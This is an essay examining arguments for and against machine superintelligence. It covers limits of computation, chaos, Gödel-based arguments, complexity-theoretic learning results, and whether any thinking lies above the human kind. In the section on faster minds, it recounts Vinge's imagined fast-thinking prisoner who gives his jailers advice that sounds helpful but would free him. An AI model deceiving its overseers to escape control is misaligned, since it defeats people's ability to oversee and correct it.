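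Yampolskiy is too optimistic in suggesting that machines could avoid most of these limits by using another kind of computer, such as a quantum one. For a search with no pattern to exploit, the best quantum method needs roughly the square root of the usual number of tries, so the Earth-sized computer could handle about 614 switches instead of 307. A proof announced in November 2026 would show that exponential quantum speed-ups require special structure in the problem, at least when speed is measured by how many times the computer consults its input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) says the proof has passed a check in Lean but not yet independent peer review.

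### What the halting problem rules out

A computer could solve any 3-SAT problem given enough time, but some other problems can't be solved however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose someone had written such a program, a perfect tester. They could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs the tester on Contrary itself and does the opposite of what the tester predicts. Contrary runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever. The tester is wrong either way, so there can't be a perfect tester.

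A perfect tester of whether programs stop would have settled Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying to find out whether it is true since 1742. It is easy to write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception. The tester would have shown whether that program ever stops, and therefore whether the conjecture is true.

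Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but someone may still find an argument that settles a particular one, so the proof doesn't make Goldbach's conjecture unanswerable. Programmers routinely settle simple programs this way, and a machine might do it for far more programs than any person could, though it would sometimes have to give up. Yampolskiy argues that a machine can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. That seems right, because if intelligence required solving unsolvable problems, no human would count as intelligent either.

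Unusual hardware probably wouldn't get a machine past the limits of computation. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* warns that confident predictions about what machines will never do, such as beat a top professional at Go, have a poor record. It makes two exceptions, predicting that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could not. The second prediction rests on a well-supported but unproven thesis about physics. If it holds, even a machine that threw quantum particles into a black hole and decoded the radiation that came out could not solve the halting problem. Quantum computers can do some calculations much faster, but an ordinary computer with enough time could do the same ones.

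The limit is the same for a schoolchild and a superintelligence. Some philosophers argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that people can get past limits of this kind, and if they are right, this limit applies only to machines.

### Chance and chaos

A reasoner may have all the computing power it needs and still lack information. For a radioactive atom with a half-life of one day, the best possible forecast is a 50% chance that it will decay within the next day. According to standard quantum mechanics, no further information about the atom would improve that forecast. A student who has looked up the half-life can make it as well as any machine could.

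Chaos limits forecasts even when a system follows fixed rules and nothing happens by chance. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes are very different.

Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, that today's instruments are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 6.4 degrees. (These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.) The error grows from 0.1 to 6.4 degrees in six doublings, so the forecast is useful for 12 days. If the instruments were a thousand times more accurate, the error would start at 0.0001 degrees. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after 20 days it would reach about 0.1 degrees, the same error that today's instruments start with.

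| Instruments | Starting error (degrees) | Doublings until useless | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.1 | 6 | 12 days |
| A thousand times better | 0.0001 | About 16 | About 32 days |
| A million times better | 0.0000001 | About 26 | About 52 days |

In general, the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the largest tolerable error to the starting error, so making the starting error a thousand times smaller adds about ten doublings. A forecast for a whole year would need a starting error below 10^−54 degrees, a precision that has no meaning because temperature is an average over jostling molecules. Real weather is harder to predict than the example because small errors grow faster than large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

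Greater intelligence can improve a forecast by making better use of the measurements. If human forecasters' starting error were effectively eight times larger than it needed to be, a perfect reasoner with the same instruments could forecast six days further ahead, because an error that doubles every two days takes six days to grow eightfold. Beyond that, more intelligence would not extend the forecast, though the reasoner could still become more intelligent and get much better at mathematics or engineering.

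Genewein and colleagues include economies, societies and living organisms among the systems too complex to simulate with enough precision. A machine might have to wait five years to find out how a new drug affects patients over that period. We know much less about how unpredictable societies are than about how unpredictable weather is, and forecasting contests are one way to find out.

Prediction isn't always necessary, though. A cyclist can't predict every wobble a minute ahead but stays upright by correcting each one as it comes. Similarly, a machine that takes new measurements every day never has to rely on a month-old forecast. Hutter's point about small differences near the top also applies to forecasting, since a coffee trader who can foresee a frost two days before anyone else will make a lot of money.

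### Limits that nobody can calculate yet

Walsh also raises the possibility that some limits emerge from complexity and don't follow from any known law. His example is Dunbar's number. Primate species with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, which suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit that nobody could calculate in advance.

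This is the strongest part of his argument, because Yampolskiy can't reply with figures for a limit that nobody has found. But Dunbar's number is a poor precedent for a low limit. It rises with brain size, so it limits brains of a particular size, and engineers can build bigger machines. Yampolskiy's suggestion that the constants of physics might change over time also does little to support Yampolskiy's position, since a change could lower a limit as easily as raise it.

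The known limits rule out an all-knowing machine. They leave people no room for improvement at some tasks, such as predicting a fair coin, and perhaps not much at others, such as forecasting the weather. But they do not by themselves cap intelligence near the human level, and the limits on computing are far above that level. To defend premise 3, someone would have to find an emergent limit of the kind Walsh has in mind, or show that something stops machines in particular.

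## Arguments that machines are barred and humans are not

Physics and mathematics limit brains and computers alike, so those limits give people no lasting advantage. Premise 3 would be much stronger if a barrier stopped machines but not people. Some philosophers and scientists think they have found one in mathematical insight, the complexity of the brain, the difficulty of learning from examples or the social side of thought.

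### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published the oldest of these arguments in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, precise enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

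For any formal system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers, G, that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. That is what G means, so G is true.

Lucas's argument then goes as follows.

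1. Suppose a machine can prove everything that a human mathematician can, and nothing else. Its proofs all belong to some formal system, F.
2. F is consistent, because the mathematician's reasoning is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine can't prove F's version of G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the machine doesn't match the mathematician after all, and neither does any other machine.

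The weak point is step 4. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the mathematician can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove that too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. By step 1, F captures everything the mathematician could ever prove, so knowing that F is consistent would mean knowing that one's own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

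People have been wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what looked like obvious laws of logic. In 1902, when his second volume was already at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that one of those laws led to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A human mathematician might be in the same position, reasoning consistently but unable to prove it.

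Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are slips, which people correct, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it runs into a contradiction. Alan Turing had made the point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

Penrose's 1994 version starts from the mathematician's belief that her own methods are sound, so she doesn't have to inspect F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that this belief by itself leads any reasoner who is certain of it to a contradiction. The contradiction is then no reason to reject the idea that the mathematician is a machine.

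A simpler example also shows that missing one sentence isn't a sign of inferior intelligence. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't make them better thinkers than Lucas.

Penrose accepted that his conclusion needs new physics, because the known laws appear to be computable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that an uncomputable quantum process takes place in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states involved would break down within about 10^−13 seconds, while nerve cells work over thousandths of a second. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions, but no experiment has found an uncomputable process in the brain or anywhere else.

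### Whether a machine has to model the brain

The next argument needs no new physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain obeys the known laws. They argue that it is too complex for anyone to describe mathematically in the way a computer would require:

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
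2. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No one can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

The behaviour of a "complex" system, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, depends on a long history and not just on the last step or two, and averaging over time or space loses information about it. Turbulence, such as the swirling of a river behind a bridge, is one of their simpler examples. They compare a machine with human-level intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and say it is "not possible (and this means: not ever)" to build a machine with even the general ability of a crow.

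Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, disputes step 1. He distinguishes between emulating a system, which means following the same procedure in detail, and simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. A schoolchild multiplies 37 by 24 in decimal with pencil and paper, and a calculator does it in binary with circuits nothing like the child's brain, but both get 888. Most AI researchers want a machine that gets the same results as people, and human intelligence covers a range, so the machine only has to fall somewhere within that range.

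Rapaport also questions step 3. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They review the existing methods, find them all inadequate, and add that a solution would require a discovery bigger than calculus, one that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman thought impossible. Rapaport replies that this shows only that no one currently knows how to do it. Before Newton and Leibniz, someone could have said the same about the mathematics of motion.

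Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for a perfect model. In their view, mathematicians can't model a complex system well enough at *any* level of exactness, and can't even explain how a parrot solves a problem it has never met. That claim is too strong for complex systems in general, since the weather is a complex system and forecasts of it are useful days ahead.

Simon (2023) calls the claim that AI can't adequately model complex dynamical systems the "linchpin" of the book. Much of the support for this claim comes from chaos, which rules out long forecasts. But predicting a system is different from building another one of the same kind. No one can forecast London's weather 60 days ahead, but a computer model can run for 60 days and produce realistic winds, fronts and rain, even though they won't match what London gets. Similarly, a simulated brain might still think even if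 its thoughts soon differed from those of the original person.

Language models raise a problem for step 2. Their developers start without a theory that predicts what the program will write, and adjust billions of numbers until it gets better at predicting text. Often the only way to find out how it will answer a question is to ask it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the finished program is itself a mathematical model of human writing. But that would mean someone has built a useful model of one of the most complex things people do, which counts against step 3.

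The first edition appeared a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the second, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument and apply it to language models. They say that AI systems are pieces of mathematics that "cannot think, feel, or will", and that a language model works out a likely continuation of a text without understanding what it receives or produces. They also argue that no amount of training text could be enough, because a conversation of only a few exchanges can go in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy.

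The number is right, but it doesn't prove much, because success depends on whether a learner can find patterns that carry over to new cases. There are almost 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than anyone could memorise, yet a child who has learned a short procedure can add any of them. People, too, have heard only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

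In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a theorem about whether a learner can find such patterns in a reasonable time. They use it to argue against the project of producing a human-like mind by training a program on examples of what people do. They don't claim that thought is uncomputable, and they regard the idea of cognition as computation as useful for studying the mind.

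In the theorem, a situation is a string of bits, and each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and the learner can use any method. It must find a program, below a certain length, that picks a human-like response noticeably more often than guessing would, if such a program exists. "Practical" means fast in the same sense as for 3-SAT, and the theorem assumes that no practical method, even one that uses random choices, can solve NP-hard problems.

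Under those conditions, no practical method is guaranteed to succeed. The proof builds on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. Someone with a method that always succeeded could use it to distinguish data that a short program generated from data that no short program can predict better than chance. Hirahara showed that a problem of this kind is NP-hard, so if that method were practical, it would contradict the assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems people build in the near future will be "decoys" that resemble human minds only superficially.

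The theorem is striking because its standard for success is so low. If a situation has four equally common responses, guessing is right 25% of the time, and a program that was reliably right 30% of the time would meet it. If the theorem applies to human behaviour, even such a program is out of reach.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof doesn't show that AGI through machine learning is impossible. The paper containing the proof discusses examples of human behaviour in its abstract and introduction, but the proof in its appendix lets the examples come from any source that a fast program could imitate. Human behaviour may be much easier to learn than the hardest of these sources.

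A cipher shows how hard it could be, in the worst case, to learn behaviour from examples. Suppose each "situation" is a number and the "behaviour" is the first bit of that number after encryption with a secret key. A short program containing the key would be right every time, but a learner with only the examples would have to break the cipher. Human behaviour is more regular. Someone who hears "good morning" usually says something similar back, and a person who is polite to one shopkeeper tends to be polite to the next.

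Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need an exact definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for the patterns that a given learning system finds first, since all practical systems favour some patterns over others. A summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language scholars, includes a similar condition when it describes the learning problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Children pick up human behaviour in a few years, so good starting assumptions must make a great difference. Evolution may have supplied those assumptions over millions of years, and engineers may or may not find equally good ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that they will, and he agrees that no one has shown AGI to be inevitable.

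### The ranking of machines by what they can learn

Denning and Lewis, in American Scientist, base their case on what AI had achieved by 2019. Level 0 of their ranking contains devices such as thermostats, which learn nothing. Level 1 contains programs that follow human-written rules, such as Deep Blue and XCON. XCON chose computer parts for customers in the 1980s and reportedly saved its owner $25 million a year. Level 2 contains neural networks, programs made of many simple linked units, which learn from examples people have labelled. Level 3 machines improve without a trainer. AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo, learned chess in 9 hours and Go in 13 days by playing against itself. Level 4 contains large groups of interacting programs.

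A machine at level 5 would be creative without a human team. One at level 6 would reason, understand and be self-aware. Denning and Lewis saw progress at levels 2 to 4 but none towards the top two. They think this is because creativity depends on many people judging what is new and worthwhile, and because much of what we think we know is spread across the people around us. They infer that software working by itself can't be generally intelligent, and suggest that the peak of AI may be machines that work in teams with people.

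Denning and Lewis are right that human intelligence depends on other people. A child who grew up without hearing any language would not invent calculus. But it doesn't follow that human intelligence is uncomputable. If every member of a group follows a procedure that a computer could carry out, then one large computer could carry out all of them, including the messages between members. The group could do something uncomputable only if one of its members, or something in their surroundings, already did. Penrose claimed that individual people do, but Denning and Lewis add no evidence for this.

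A narrower conclusion, that an *isolated* program can't be generally intelligent, would be easier to defend. But language models are hardly isolated. They learn from the writing of millions of people, and they can ask questions, receive corrections and pass their work to other programs.

### From human-level machines to the top tier

These arguments all concern human abilities, and most concern ordinary ones like holding a conversation, so they apply to transcendental intelligence only indirectly. If no machine can match people in every ability, then no machine can surpass them in every ability either. Landgrebe and Smith use this inference to argue against runaway self-improvement, which requires a machine to design a more intelligent machine. They say the machine would at first have to persuade people to help it, and they think only an AGI could do that. But companies already employ thousands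 of people to help machines do AI research, so the machine would need to do little persuading. A program that was excellent at programming and mathematics but weak elsewhere might be enough to design a more intelligent machine.

The indirect step has a drawback for defenders of premise 3. If machines reach the human level, these arguments have failed, and they give no reason to expect a second barrier above that level. So it makes sense to check their predictions against current systems.

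Landgrebe and Smith made the most specific predictions, writing that conversation programs would respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or persistently fail to understand a pun. Language models in 2026 still make both mistakes at times, but usually they don't. Landgrebe and Smith also held that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a group who think current models already have general intelligence. They say that the models perform at a level comparable to human experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Genewein and colleagues disagree because the models are still poor at learning after training and at robust planning.

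Landgrebe and Smith can still say that a language model doesn't understand what it writes. That may be true, but their original claim was about what machines can do, and the two marks of transcendental intelligence depend on performance. Someone who loses every negotiation to a machine is no better off because the machine didn't understand the contract. Their comparison with crows has held up better. A wild crow finds food, avoids danger and solves unfamiliar physical problems for years without a technician, and no robot has done anything similar. This is evidence of a large gap in 2026, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent. The more modest claim that nobody can predict in detail what a particular brain will do next does survive.

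The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is harder to check, because it concerns how the computation required grows as situations get larger, and no single machine can disprove it. Still, language models predict what people will write far better than chance, even over very long passages, so human writing is probably not among the hardest cases the theorem covers. If the standard assumption holds, there is still no practical learning method that works for every kind of data.

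Even a repaired version of the theorem would have little bearing on transcendental intelligence, because the theorem is about copying people and there are no examples of transcendental behaviour to copy. A machine would have to get there another way, probably by trying things and keeping what works, as AlphaZero did with only the rules of the game and a record of who won. Some searches are too large for any computer, which limits this method, but people face the same limit.

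Lucas's argument does not imply that any particular piece of mathematics is beyond every machine. For any finite list of theorems, some program can print all the proofs, so a machine could match everything that human mathematicians ever publish without refuting him. Machines can also handle Gödel's own reasoning. Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson did the same for both theorems in 2013. If people had a kind of insight that programs lack, one might expect programs to get stuck on some recognisable class of problems that mathematicians find manageable, but no one has identified such a class.

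It remains true that anyone who reasons by one fixed and consistent set of rules will miss some truths of arithmetic. A program can get around a particular G by adding it to its axioms, but the enlarged system has a new G. Turing studied repeating this step indefinitely and found that the hard part is deciding how to continue the series. Mathematicians face similar decisions when they consider new axioms for set theory, which they can't prove and have to judge by their consequences. Choosing such axioms comes closer to a conceptual leap than anything else in the argument, but nobody has shown that people make these judgements by a method that a program couldn't use.

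Level 5 in Denning and Lewis's ranking is also close to the first mark. The disputed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis might put a machine there, depending on how much people contributed and whether the proof contains a new concept or an ingenious combination of old ones. Denning and Lewis doubted that a machine could ever reach level 5 on its own, because they see creativity as a social process. That reason counts against an isolated program, but much less against one that learns from people and gets their judgement on its work.

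### Whether anyone could recognise general intelligence

Even if someone writes a program with general intelligence, a reliable procedure for recognising it may be impossible.

A version of Turing's halting proof shows that no program can examine every program and report whether its answers are those of an intelligent machine. If such a tester existed, it could be used to find out whether any program P stops. We would build a program Q that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like a machine already known to be intelligent. If P runs forever, Q never answers anything. Q therefore gives intelligent answers if and only if P stops, so testing Q would reveal whether P stops. No program can do this for every P, so the tester cannot exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on a program's answers, except those that all programs have or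 none do.

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this theorem that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, by the physicist Matthew Fox, disputes that inference. Rice's theorem covers only what a program answers, and intelligence probably also depends on how quickly it answers. People would consider ChatGPT less intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. If intelligence requires answering within a time limit, the proof about Q fails. If P ran for a million years before stopping, Q would be too slow to count as intelligent, so the tester's verdict would no longer show whether P stops.

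Fox doesn't conclude that a tester exists, because some properties that depend on how a program works are also undecidable. One example is having a certain number of internal states and also stopping on every input. He considers the question open until there is an exact definition of intelligence.

Even a proof of undecidability would rule out only a procedure that works for every possible machine. Researchers could still reach a well-founded judgement about one particular machine, just as programmers can often tell that a particular program will stop. An examiner can always run a machine on a fixed list of questions with a time limit. But a machine that only stored the right answers would also pass, so the examiner needs questions that the machine's builders couldn't have foreseen.

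## Whether any kind of thinking lies above the human kind

Premise 1 is true only if a transcendental machine could acquire some important ability that an advanced machine never could. Advanced machines use methods and concepts that people already have, so the ability must also be one that people could never acquire. If a person with unlimited time and paper could learn everything that a transcendental machine could, then transcendental intelligence is human thinking with more speed, more memory and more copies.

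### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that only thinks faster than ours. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. In one of their days, he has more than 2,700 years to devise advice that sounds helpful but would also set him free. Strong superhumanity would involve more than extra speed. Vinge found it hard to describe, so he asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast. A thousand years of dog life might not produce a single human insight unless someone rewired the dog's brain first.

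In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. For example, a person's mind copied into software and run at 1,000 times normal speed would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A million copies of a good engineer who can share their notes instantly would be an example. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. To explain quality, Bostrom points to animals that can't match human abilities even after intensive training by people.

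Only strong superhumanity and quality superintelligence would be higher kinds of thinking. Both writers illustrate the idea by comparing humans with dogs and other animals, because nobody has an example of thinking above the human kind. Meeting the standard for ASI wouldn't show that a machine had a higher kind of thinking, since it could meet that standard through speed and numbers alone.

### The argument that people can understand anything explicable

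The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no kind of thinking is higher than the human kind. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained.

He compares this with systems for writing numbers. Roman numerals run out, because ever larger numbers need ever more new symbols. The ten digits we use today, with their value set by position, can express any whole number. A better system might be quicker to write, but it couldn't express a whole number that the digits can't. Deutsch thinks that minds crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create new explanations without limit, and that there is nothing further to cross. In outline, his argument is:

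1. If something can be explained, some physical mind could hold the explanation, and a computer could process it.
2. People with pencil and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time.
3. If an explanation is only too long or too slow for us, notes and computers can make up the difference.
4. If we could not understand it even with such help, that part of the world would not really be explicable, and believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural.

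Step 2 is standard computer science, and step 1 follows if minds are physical and physics is computable. Step 4 is hasty, because something might be inexplicable to us and still have a natural explanation that another sort of mind could grasp.

The comparison with numbers also suggests that human thinking may have limits we can't detect. Digits can express every whole number, but they can't express a half until someone adds fractions, and later mathematicians added negative and complex numbers. Each system was complete for its own purpose, and people who had only whole numbers would have had trouble saying what was missing. Sceptics in online debates about human intelligence similarly ask how you would know if there were a concept you could neither express nor conceive.

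### Closed minds and chimpanzees

The philosopher Colin McGinn named the opposing view "cognitive closure" in his 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. A monkey can grasp things closed to a rat, and we can grasp things closed to a monkey. McGinn sees no reason why this series should end with a mind that is open to everything.

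McGinn's example is consciousness. We learn about our experiences only by looking inward, and about the brain only through our senses. He thinks that some natural property of the brain connects the two, but that we can't form a concept of it from either source. A different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

The example is weaker than the general idea, because a problem can look closed when it is only hard. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, chemists were working it out from starlight. But our inability to name a theory that is closed to us doesn't show that there are none, since chimpanzees can't name quantum theory as something they fail to understand.

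Chimpanzees are the best evidence that one species can be unable to understand what another understands. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, and for nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua did well at many physical tasks but never learned to talk. No chimpanzee has learned algebra, even with longer teaching, and it seems unlikely that one that thought faster would.

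One side in the online debates attributes most of the gap between people and other apes to language, which lets each generation start from what the previous one knew. On this view, people may be only modestly cleverer than other apes, and machines can't repeat the gain because language can be gained only once. Supporters cite children who grew up without human company and seemed little better than animals at solving problems. Those cases are few and poorly documented, and severe neglect harms a child's development in other ways. Gua's case suggests that exposure to language isn't enough without a brain that can use it.

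Those on the other side reply that language is a crude way to pass on knowledge. A professor may spend years bringing a student up to her own level, and often fails, while a program can be copied in minutes with everything it has learned. They add that, on an evolutionary timescale, humans built civilisations almost as soon as they could. The first animal able to do something is unlikely to be the best possible at it, so humans may be close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation needs. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the highest possible, but a higher intelligence might still use the same kind of thinking.

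The argument that humans have already crossed a threshold has another difficulty. If "universal" is a yes-or-no property, it should be possible to say which people have it. Few would claim that every adult, given a computer and unlimited time without aging, would eventually come up with quantum mechanics. If only some would, the line falls within the human range, and nobody knows where. If universality comes in degrees, a machine might have more of it than anyone alive. Deutsch could answer that people differ in interest and knowledge rather than in basic capacity, but this is hard to test because nobody lives long enough.

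### A million years of arithmetic

According to step 2 of Deutsch's argument, a person given a superior machine's program on paper could in principle carry it out by hand over a million years. This case is therefore a fair test of how much follows from that step.

Suppose the program is the size of a language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, and needs about two arithmetic operations per number to produce each word or piece of a word. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would complete about 3 × 10^13 operations in a million years, enough to produce one paragraph of roughly 160 words. That paragraph might describe a cure for a disease or a new theory of matter.

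A person who carries out the steps of a program by hand doesn't come to understand it by doing so, because each step is only a multiplication or an addition. A child can likewise follow the rules for long division without knowing why they work. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with an imagined man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, although he knows no Chinese. Some of Searle's critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. If they are right, the person carrying out the program might help to produce a higher understanding without sharing in it.

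The ability to carry out any computation doesn't guarantee the ability to understand every result. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by a few simple rules, can also carry out any computation, and nobody thinks the grid understands anything. Deutsch must also claim that people can create the explanation for themselves or learn it from someone who has it. He may be right about that, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of computers.

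The result doesn't support McGinn either, because someone who has spent a morning multiplying in binary by rote can learn in an afternoon why the method works. A fairer test would let the machine teach. The person could ask what an unfamiliar word means, request an easier example and try some exercises. (Computed by hand, a textbook of 4,500 paragraphs would take about as long as the Earth has existed.) If patient teaching eventually got the theory across, there would be no cognitive closure. If it failed with every human pupil while other machines learned the theory easily, people would be in the position of the chimpanzee.

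Unlike chimpanzees, human pupils can follow written rules of any kind, check each step of a proof and take notes on what they don't yet understand. Top chess players have also learned new ideas from a chess program. This makes the comparison with chimpanzees less alarming, but it leaves open whether a person who accepts every step of a proof will always come to understand the idea behind it.

### Fifty parts and four places

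Even if Deutsch is right in principle, minds could still differ in speed and memory. A phone and the world's largest supercomputer can carry out the same computations, given enough time and storage, but the supercomputer is far more capable in practice.

Memory limits people more than they usually notice. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that working memory, which stores what we are thinking about at the moment, can hold about four items. An argument might have fifty parts, each with a stronger and a weaker version, and work only if every group of three parts is consistent. Once a version of each part had been chosen, a person could check the argument one group at a time, because three items fit into working memory. At one group a second, checking all 19,600 groups would take about five and a half hours.

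Finding the right version is much harder. There are 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. A person who tried them one by one would need about 700 billion years, while a computer that tested a billion combinations a second would need 13 days. Better methods would shorten both times, but the person would still take far longer.

A person who found or was given the right version would know that the argument is consistent but might never see why. Experts usually get around this limit by grouping parts together. A chess master sees a castled king and its pawns as one item, and a good teacher may be able to divide fifty parts into four groups with few links between them. Some arguments may have no such grouping. Paper helps with storage, but the person still has to make every comparison using the same four places. A mind with fifty places could take in the whole argument at once, just as we can see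 directly that if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Anna is taller than Carl.

By the test for premise 1 this is a difference in amount, because the person can check everything that the larger mind sees. In practice, the difference could decide which of them makes the discovery. Engineers also may not be able to simply enlarge working memory. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), warns that it isn't like the memory chips in a computer. Adding chips to a simulated brain wouldn't give it a fifth place. Differences in working memory between people may depend on how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which depends partly on how the brain is organised. Getting from four places to fifty might therefore require a new design, like Vinge's rewired dog, which would make it harder to distinguish a difference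 in amount from a difference in kind.

### The view that only the equipment is better

Some people conclude that we should speak of "super-equipped" intelligence instead of "superintelligence". They note that researchers explaining why machines will surpass us usually mention faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge. In their view, these advantages would let machines do more of the kind of thinking humans already do, but would not give them a higher kind.

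One defence of this view defines intelligence as the resolution of conflicts under constraints, such as too little information or incompatible demands. It holds that there are exactly eight ways of doing this, and that a mind which used all eight perfectly would have reached the upper limit of intelligence. But the categories are very broad. Reinterpreting information, for example, would include rereading a smudged road sign and might also include inventing negative numbers. A machine could therefore use only these eight ways and still make conceptual leaps that no person could follow, so even a complete list might have no bearing on the first mark of transcendental intelligence.

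Supporters add that a result nobody could ever explain to a person would be noise, not intelligence, just as a mathematician whose proof no colleague can follow has failed to communicate a proof. But a proof that people can't follow can still be correct. If the proof assistant Lean has checked every step, the theorem holds even if no one ever grasps the idea behind it.

The case against a higher kind of thinking is stronger when a result has no idea behind it. Computers have solved all chess positions with up to seven pieces by working backwards from every possible ending, and one of these positions is a forced win that takes 549 moves. Grandmasters can't explain most of the moves. Perhaps nobody could, because the only reason for them may be that the computer checked all the alternatives. If so, our failure to understand the game isn't a sign of a higher kind of thinking.

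### How much room there is above experts

If thinking above the human kind differs from ours only in degree, the size of the difference matters. Sotala approached this through research on human expertise, which describes experts' two main skills as recognising patterns and running small mental simulations.

A fire lieutenant's decision shows how the first works. His crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, but the fire hardly reacted. The room was too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for a fire that hot. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed as soon as they left. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. Years of experience had taught him what a normal kitchen fire is like, and this one didn't match.

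Mental simulation is more limited, usually involving about three causes and six steps, according to the psychologist Gary Klein, whose research Sotala draws on. A professor who used three factors, inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would react to the end of socialism. Less skilled experts named two factors and relied mostly on their political views. Computer models can already handle tens of thousands of variables, although combining different kinds of model in one simulation is much harder.

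Small improvements in thinking can lead to much better predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered a forecasting contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project's best forecasters, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than its other forecasters were about events 100 days away. The superforecasters had no special knowledge of most of the topics, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider far more factors than the others. A newspaper reported that they also beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data, but its source was one unnamed participant, and the agencies have never confirmed it.

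The benefits of intelligence also show little sign of running out at the top of the human range. A long-running American study has followed more than 5,000 people who were exceptionally able as children, and compared the top and bottom quarters of the most able 1%.

| Achievement | General population | Bottom quarter of the top 1% | Top quarter of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | About 1% | 20% | 32% |
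| Patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a top-50 US university | Not given | 0.4% | 3% |

These figures are some evidence that extra intelligence does not stop being useful just above the level of a good student. They don't prove that ability alone made the difference, since universities and employers may also have treated the highest scorers better.

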